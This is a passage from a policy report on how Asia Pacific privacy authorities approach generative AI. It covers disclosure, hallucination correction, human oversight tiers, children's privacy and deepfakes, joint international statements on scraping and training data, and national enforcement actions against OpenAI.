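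Many of the 17 would fall short of Webster's standard if their systems were generative and affected customers. Some may have told people in another way, such as a label on a chatbot, and the compliance checks covered all kinds of AI. Still, the same notice could meet the Hong Kong regulator's recommendation but not the New Zealand regulator's. Singapore's rule on AI-specific notices is narrower than either recommendation because it concerns consent to training.

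Hong Kong's checklist also covers people who receive AI-generated material, advising employers to tell staff when and how to label or watermark it. New Zealand's expectations do not mention labelling.

### False outputs and corrections

Suppose the chatbot's summary of the claim file says that an insurer once rejected the customer for fraud, and nothing in the file supports this. In both places, someone should catch the error before it does harm. Webster expects the broker to have procedures for taking reasonable steps to check accuracy before using or disclosing the information, and to have a person review the output before acting on it. PCPD's checklist makes the employee responsible for proofreading and fact-checking.

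PCPD's framework calls for more human oversight when the risk is higher. For high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, a person should keep control of the decision, which PCPD calls "human-in-the-loop". Low-risk systems can run without intervention. For systems in between, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. The same model can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. For example, a translation tool for internal use is less risky than a chatbot that answers customers directly.

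The framework also treats false outputs, or "hallucinations", as largely inherent in generative models built on the transformer, the design behind most chatbots. Grounding a model in reliable documents and writing better prompts can reduce them. The framework warns human reviewers about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

In the 2026 checks, 19 of the 24 organisations handling personal data through AI said they kept a human in the loop, and the other five used the intermediate arrangement. These figures do not show how often reviewers found an error or overruled a system, and an employee who approves 200 summaries a day would also count as a human in the loop.

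Correcting a falsehood after someone has used it is harder. The broker can delete the sentence about fraud from its records if the customer asks. But if the false statement comes from the model itself, deleting the summary won't stop the chatbot from repeating it to others. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner acknowledges that generative AI tools "may not always be compatible" with people's rights to see and correct their information, but it still expects organisations to have procedures for such requests. PCPD suggests asking the AI supplier for help where necessary, but neither regulator explains how anyone would correct a trained model.

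New Zealand's expectations and Hong Kong's framework are mainly for the users and buyers of AI, so they add little to the general right to complain for someone whom a foreign chatbot falsely describes as a criminal. Singapore's approach may be more useful to that person because it also covers the companies that build the models. According to DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body, Singapore's draft divided responsibilities among model providers, system providers and the organisations that deploy the systems, and covered requests for access and correction.

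### Children

Children's privacy came up repeatedly at the forums, but usually as a separate subject from AI. At the 61st forum, members raised it in their jurisdiction reports, and Canada's federal authority led a panel on age verification. The communiqué gives the panel's topic but doesn't describe the discussion.

Age verification is awkward for a privacy authority because protecting children can mean collecting more personal data. To keep a 12-year-old off a chatbot meant for adults, a company has to check everyone's age. If it uses identity documents or face scans, it collects sensitive data from adults and children alike. Asking users for their date of birth requires much less data, but a child can easily lie.

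In the Macao communiqué, Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities said that "there are inconsistencies in how youth privacy is protected across jurisdictions". This is the closest any available communiqué comes to a finding on training data, transparency, accuracy or children. The forum did not identify the inconsistencies or propose a remedy, beyond saying it was timely to discuss what authorities should do.

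Members' general guidance on AI has little about children. Under New Zealand's expectations, organisations should take "particular care" with children when explaining the use of AI. Hong Kong's framework lists children's data among the more sensitive kinds, and organisations should consider that sensitivity when they assess risks. Neither document sets a minimum age for using AI or requires a parent's consent.

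Hong Kong's deepfake toolkit is much more specific. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Publishes (1) Guidance on Handling Abuse of AI Deepfakes* (2025) announced it that December. In PCPD's *Reaching Out to the Community* (2025), PCPD lawyer Joyce Liu explained the concern that someone could download a student's photos or videos from a public platform and use them to make a malicious deepfake.

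The toolkit therefore starts by limiting the pictures available for deepfakes. Parents should think twice before posting photos or videos of their children and should check their privacy settings, as TVB News' *Privacy Commissioner* reported. Schools should avoid publishing close-up portraits, store students' data securely and have a plan for dealing with deepfakes. The Standard's *Privacy watchdog urges caution in sharing childrens photos amid rising deepfake concerns* reported PCPD's warning that children may themselves create or share malicious deepfakes without fully understanding the legal consequences.

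The advice is sensible, but it leaves most of the work to families and schools and little to the companies whose tools make the images. It also does little to protect a student whose classmate takes the photo.

Legal protection against sexual deepfakes of classmates can differ from place to place. Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, has stressed that the city's privacy ordinance applies to anyone who gathers or uses personal data to make a deepfake, according to PCPD's *Promoting AI Security* (2026). New Zealand's law exempts individuals who use personal information for domestic purposes, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *AI and the Information Privacy Principles* (2023) notes that the exemption does not apply where the use would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. A sexual deepfake of a classmate would presumably meet that test. In Singapore, speakers discussing smart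 glasses and similar devices raised the concern that exceptions for public data and for personal or domestic use may leave bystanders with little recourse, Koek and Curatella report. A student whose picture was already public could face a similar problem under privacy law, though other laws may help.

Hong Kong's PCPD has since set up a pilot with the government's Digital Policy Office to help 15 publicly funded schools with their own use of AI. The first phase lasts six months. The schools receive free privacy guidance and technical advice while they introduce AI tools, according to PCPD.

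## Commitments, joint statements and enforcement

APPA has committed its members to very little on AI. Many of them have signed much more demanding texts elsewhere, mostly through the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA), and a few have taken action against OpenAI under their own laws.

### What APPA itself has agreed

The only shared conclusion reported from Tokyo in 2024 was a sentence on the need for "proactive approaches to privacy regulation". Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted declaration on proactive approaches to privacy regulation following APPA Forum* (2024) makes much more of this, listing it as a declaration that regulators adopted and adding that they agreed on a joint effort "to establish a unified framework for data protection".

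The claim of a unified framework is probably wrong. Such a framework would have been a remarkable step for a forum that does not adopt common positions, yet the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose commissioner attended, mentions neither a framework nor a declaration. Members had used the same sentence in Sydney the year before. The Macao communiqué, issued a year after Tokyo, does not mention a framework or a working group that might be drafting one.

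Talk of unity is common around these meetings, which may explain the mistaken belief that the forum changes national law. After the Sydney forum, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) published a quotation about working together "to create a unified response" to new technologies. The quotation expresses a hope for cooperation and does not change any country's law.

The members' clearest joint product is a technical guide, the APPA Technology Working Group's *Guide to Getting Started with Anonymisation* (2025). Nine authorities wrote it, and it takes organisations through five steps, from sorting their data to managing the remaining risk. In its worked example, a gym wants to share customer records with a marketing company. The gym deletes the names, reduces each birth date to a year and each postcode to its first two digits, and replaces weight and height with a broad body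 mass index range. Then it counts how many customers share each combination of these values. The smallest group has four people, and removing it could raise the minimum to five, the level that Singapore's authority recommends alongside other safeguards.

A company could use this method on customer records before training a model on them. It would not help much with text from the open web, because the guide is for simple, structured datasets. AI comes up only in an annex entry on Korean guidance. The working group added a disclaimer that the guide's views do not necessarily reflect the official policy of APPA or the group's members.

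### Agreements at the Hong Kong forum

Korea's authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), announced the working group on the illegal distribution of personal information on 17 June 2026, the second day of the Hong Kong forum. Digital Policy Alert lists it under data governance across all industries and marks it as still under deliberation. PCPD, the host, did not mention the group in its own account five days later. The group could deal with AI, since leaked records are useful to scammers who use cloned voices, but AI does not appear to be the reason for it.

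Hong Kong and the Philippines also renewed their cooperation during the forum. According to MLex's *Philippines, Hong Kong bolster cross-border privacy cooperation* (2026), they signed an affirmation that builds on a 2023 memorandum and covers enforcement and information sharing. The article does not mention AI. Marketing-Interactive's *HK and PH ink deal to strengthen collaboration* reported that the earlier memorandum let the two authorities share information about investigations and help each other with cross-border data breaches. They could presumably use it if a chatbot leaked the conversations of customers in both places.

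Two other agreements do cover AI. The day before the forum opened, Korea signed memorandums with Singapore and Hong Kong that provide for exchanging information and good practice on AI privacy policy, according to MLex's *South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong agree to strengthen privacy cooperation* (2026). They also cover mutual help in investigations, which could make it easier to share case papers. But each memorandum is between two authorities, and the forum was only the occasion for signing it.

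### Joint texts on AI

Between June 2023 and February 2026, APPA members signed or sponsored at least eight joint texts that bear on AI.

| Date | Text | APPA members that signed or sponsored it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | G7 authorities' statement on generative AI | Canada, Japan, United States |
| August 2023 | First statement on data scraping | Australia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Mexico, New Zealand |
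| October 2023 | GPA resolution on generative AI | Canada, Hong Kong, Japan, Korea, Mexico (all co-sponsors) |
| October 2024 | Concluding statement on data scraping | The same six as in August 2023 |
| September 2025 | GPA resolution on training data | Australia (sponsor); co-sponsors include Hong Kong |
| September 2025 | GPA resolution on human oversight | Canada (sponsor); co-sponsors include Hong Kong |
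| September 2025 | Statement on data governance for AI | Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Korea, Macao, New Zealand |
| February 2026 | Statement on AI-generated imagery | British Columbia, Canada, Colombia, Hong Kong, Korea, New Zealand, Peru, Philippines, Queensland, Singapore |

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) came out within weeks of the Mexico City forum, where regulators had reportedly put companies "on notice" that existing law covered AI. Regulators from seven countries made the same point in the statement, in more detail. Under the statement, companies need legal authority for the personal data in their training sets, in what users type and in what the model generates. They should also guard against attacks that extract training data, and people should be able to see, correct and erase their information.

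In August 2023, 12 authorities issued the first joint statement on data scraping. They told social media companies that privacy law generally still protects personal information that people have made public, and that the sites hosting it must protect it from unlawful scraping. A site might, for example, limit how many profiles one account can visit in an hour. Sixteen authorities backed the concluding statement of October 2024, a number also given in PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner Signs a Global Joint Statement on Privacy-protecting AI* (2025). This statement extended the demands to the platforms' own AI, so a social network that keeps scrapers out must still follow privacy law when it trains a language model on its users' posts.

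The Global Privacy Assembly's first resolution on generative AI, the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), is the most detailed of the texts. Members said that developers should use personal data for training only if the system's purpose requires it, and only after assessing the privacy impact. Developers should also document where their datasets came from and their legal authority to use them, and allow outside auditors to test their models. Members committed to enforcing privacy law on generative AI and called on one another to coordinate that enforcement.

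Much of this concerns the companies that build models. If developers followed the resolution, a Hong Kong retailer that wanted to check its supplier's training data would have documents to look at.

In September 2025 the GPA returned to training data with a resolution that Australia's national authority sponsored. Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025) quotes its central statement that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis" for processing personal data. Regulators must also consider what privacy the person could reasonably expect, and developers should ask whether they could train the model without personal data.

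The exception for scraped data in Singapore's July 2026 guidelines is somewhat at odds with this. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the exception is itself a legal basis and the resolution rejects only the idea that being public is automatically enough. But the resolution gives more weight to what a blogger could have expected when she published.

Canada sponsored the other AI resolution of 2025, on human oversight of decisions that involve AI. Under the resolution, oversight is meaningful only if the overseer has the authority to disagree with the system, enough training and resources, and a chance to step in before the decision takes effect. Organisations should judge overseers on whether they did the checking, not on what they decided. These would be useful tests to apply to the organisations in Hong Kong's compliance checks that said they kept a human in the loop.

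PCPD reported that GPA members adopted both resolutions unanimously. The Future of Privacy Forum noted one abstention, by the US Federal Trade Commission, so "unanimously" seems to mean that nobody voted against them.

The data governance statement is friendlier to industry. Regulators from Australia, Korea, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom first signed it in Paris in February 2025, and 20 authorities signed it in Seoul that September, according to the *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025), published by CNIL, the French authority. The signatories committed to clarifying the legal bases for processing data with AI, monitoring its effects and encouraging innovation "while reducing legal uncertainty". Most of these commitments concern the regulators' own work, and a company could welcome nearly all of them.

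The *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, February 2026) has the widest support, with 61 signatories. The regulators objected to systems that produce realistic pictures or videos of real people without their knowledge and consent, especially those built into social media platforms. They asked companies to prevent non-consensual intimate images, respond quickly to requests to remove harmful content, and protect children with stronger safeguards. The statement gives companies more of the responsibility than Hong Kong's deepfake toolkit did, but it names no companies and sets no deadlines.

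Only eight of the 15 APPA members that had met in Macao three months earlier signed this text. Japan, Macao, Thailand and California did not. Nor did Australia's national authority, perhaps because a separate online safety regulator handles intimate images there. Mexico's signature came from a new privacy unit in the ministry that took over from the INAI, but it is unclear whether the unit has also taken the INAI's place in APPA.

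An authority may not sign for administrative reasons, such as a slow approval process, so a missing signature is poor evidence of disagreement. Still, Japan signed neither of the latest two statements, and Singapore, which runs APPA's secretariat, appears in the table only once. If APPA had needed every active member's agreement, it might have produced a weaker version of these texts or none, whereas a looser coalition can go ahead with the authorities that are willing.

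### How APPA connects to the GPA and the G7

The G7 statement, the 2023 resolution and the imagery statement do not mention APPA. Its links to the bodies that issued them are mostly through individual commissioners. Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, co-chairs the GPA's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (IEWG), which coordinated the imagery statement. Her office reported on the group's work to the 63rd forum, according to PCPD (2025), and again to the 65th. In 2025 Chung also co-chaired the GPA's working group on AI. Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, chairs the GPA and hosted the G7 regulators in 2025.

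These reports have become a regular part of the forum. In Macao, members heard from the GPA, three of its working groups, the G7 regulators and a forum on cross-border privacy rules. In Hong Kong, networks of African, Portuguese-speaking, and British and Irish authorities reported for the first time. A small authority can learn from these updates which joint texts are coming and whom to ask about signing, although the published accounts include little of what the speakers said.

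APPA was also represented as a guest at the G7 privacy regulators' meeting in Canada's capital region in June 2025, a week after the 63rd forum. Singapore attended on behalf of APPA's Governance Committee, and Korea attended for the GPA. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 データ保護・プライバシー機関 コミュニケ* (2025) records that the guests came to discuss closer cooperation between international networks. The seven G7 authorities adopted the meeting's statement on innovation and children's privacy in their own name.

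The G7 regulators' technology group was already planning to share knowledge about AI agents at that meeting, a year before APPA's roundtable on the subject. In June 2026, eight days after the Hong Kong forum ended, APPA joined the G7 regulators again in Paris, where agentic AI was on the agenda, according to PIPC (2026). The timing would have made it easy to pass on what members had said in Hong Kong. PIPC's release, published during the meeting, does not name APPA's representative or describe any contribution from the forum.

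### Three cases against OpenAI

Enforcement has remained national, and the three best-known cases among APPA members went differently. Japan's authority issued OpenAI with a warning in June 2023. It told the company not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent, and to explain in Japanese how it used people's data, but imposed no penalty. That July, Korea fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than US$3,000, for its delay in reporting a leak that exposed the payment details of 687 Korean users. Korea can fine companies far more heavily, and has since imposed a record 624.7 billion won on the retailer Coupang for data breaches, according to PIPC's *What's New*. The OpenAI fine did not settle whether the company could lawfully train on Koreans' data. Canada took up the larger question of whether such training is lawful. Its federal authority began investigating ChatGPT in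 April 2023, and Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the following month to examine consent, openness, access, accuracy and whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate. That investigation was still open in mid-2025.

Each authority acted under its own statute, so there is no reason to attribute these cases to APPA. The British Columbia and Canadian federal authorities are both APPA members, but they investigated together under Canadian arrangements. The G7 authorities' 2023 statement mentioned investigations and "a regulatory notice", presumably referring to Canada and Japan, so regulators were at least telling one another about the cases.

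### The case for informal exchange

Commissioners generally defend the forum as a place to learn. Chung told delegates in Hong Kong that APPA gives authorities "a platform to connect, exchange views and share practical experiences". New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, said much the same in 2025.

This argument has merit. An authority with a small staff cannot work out alone how to question an AI company about its training data. A colleague elsewhere who has done it can explain which documents to ask for and which answers turned out to be evasive, and will speak more freely if the conversation will go unpublished. Another regulator could copy an exercise like Hong Kong's compliance checks on 60 organisations after one presentation. None of this needs a resolution, and trying to negotiate one could easily use up a two-day meeting.

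APPA's communiqués record no promise on AI that a member could later break, and outsiders cannot check whether the forum's discussions change what members do. The communiqué covering the roundtable on agentic AI could read the same whether or not the roundtable changed how a regulator handles complaints. Members also meet elsewhere, so it is hard to tell what APPA adds. Five weeks after they led that roundtable, Chung and Singapore's commissioner sat on a panel about generative AI at a separate gathering of Asian regulators in Singapore, according to PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner Promotes China’s Initiative at Asia DPA Exchange* (2026).

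The written commitments are not very firm either. In 2023 the GPA resolved only to "consider presenting" an interim report on generative AI at its next assembly, and neither of its calls to coordinate enforcement set a target or a date. Signing a text also takes much less work than running an investigation. But when a text is published, outsiders can at least compare what regulators agreed with what they later do, as with Singapore's rule on scraped data.

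The forum is probably useful to its members, partly because its discussions are secret. That justifies keeping the discussions private, but it is a weaker reason for publishing so little about their results. APPA could partly address this objection without adopting a common position, for instance by publishing members' jurisdiction reports with any ongoing cases removed.
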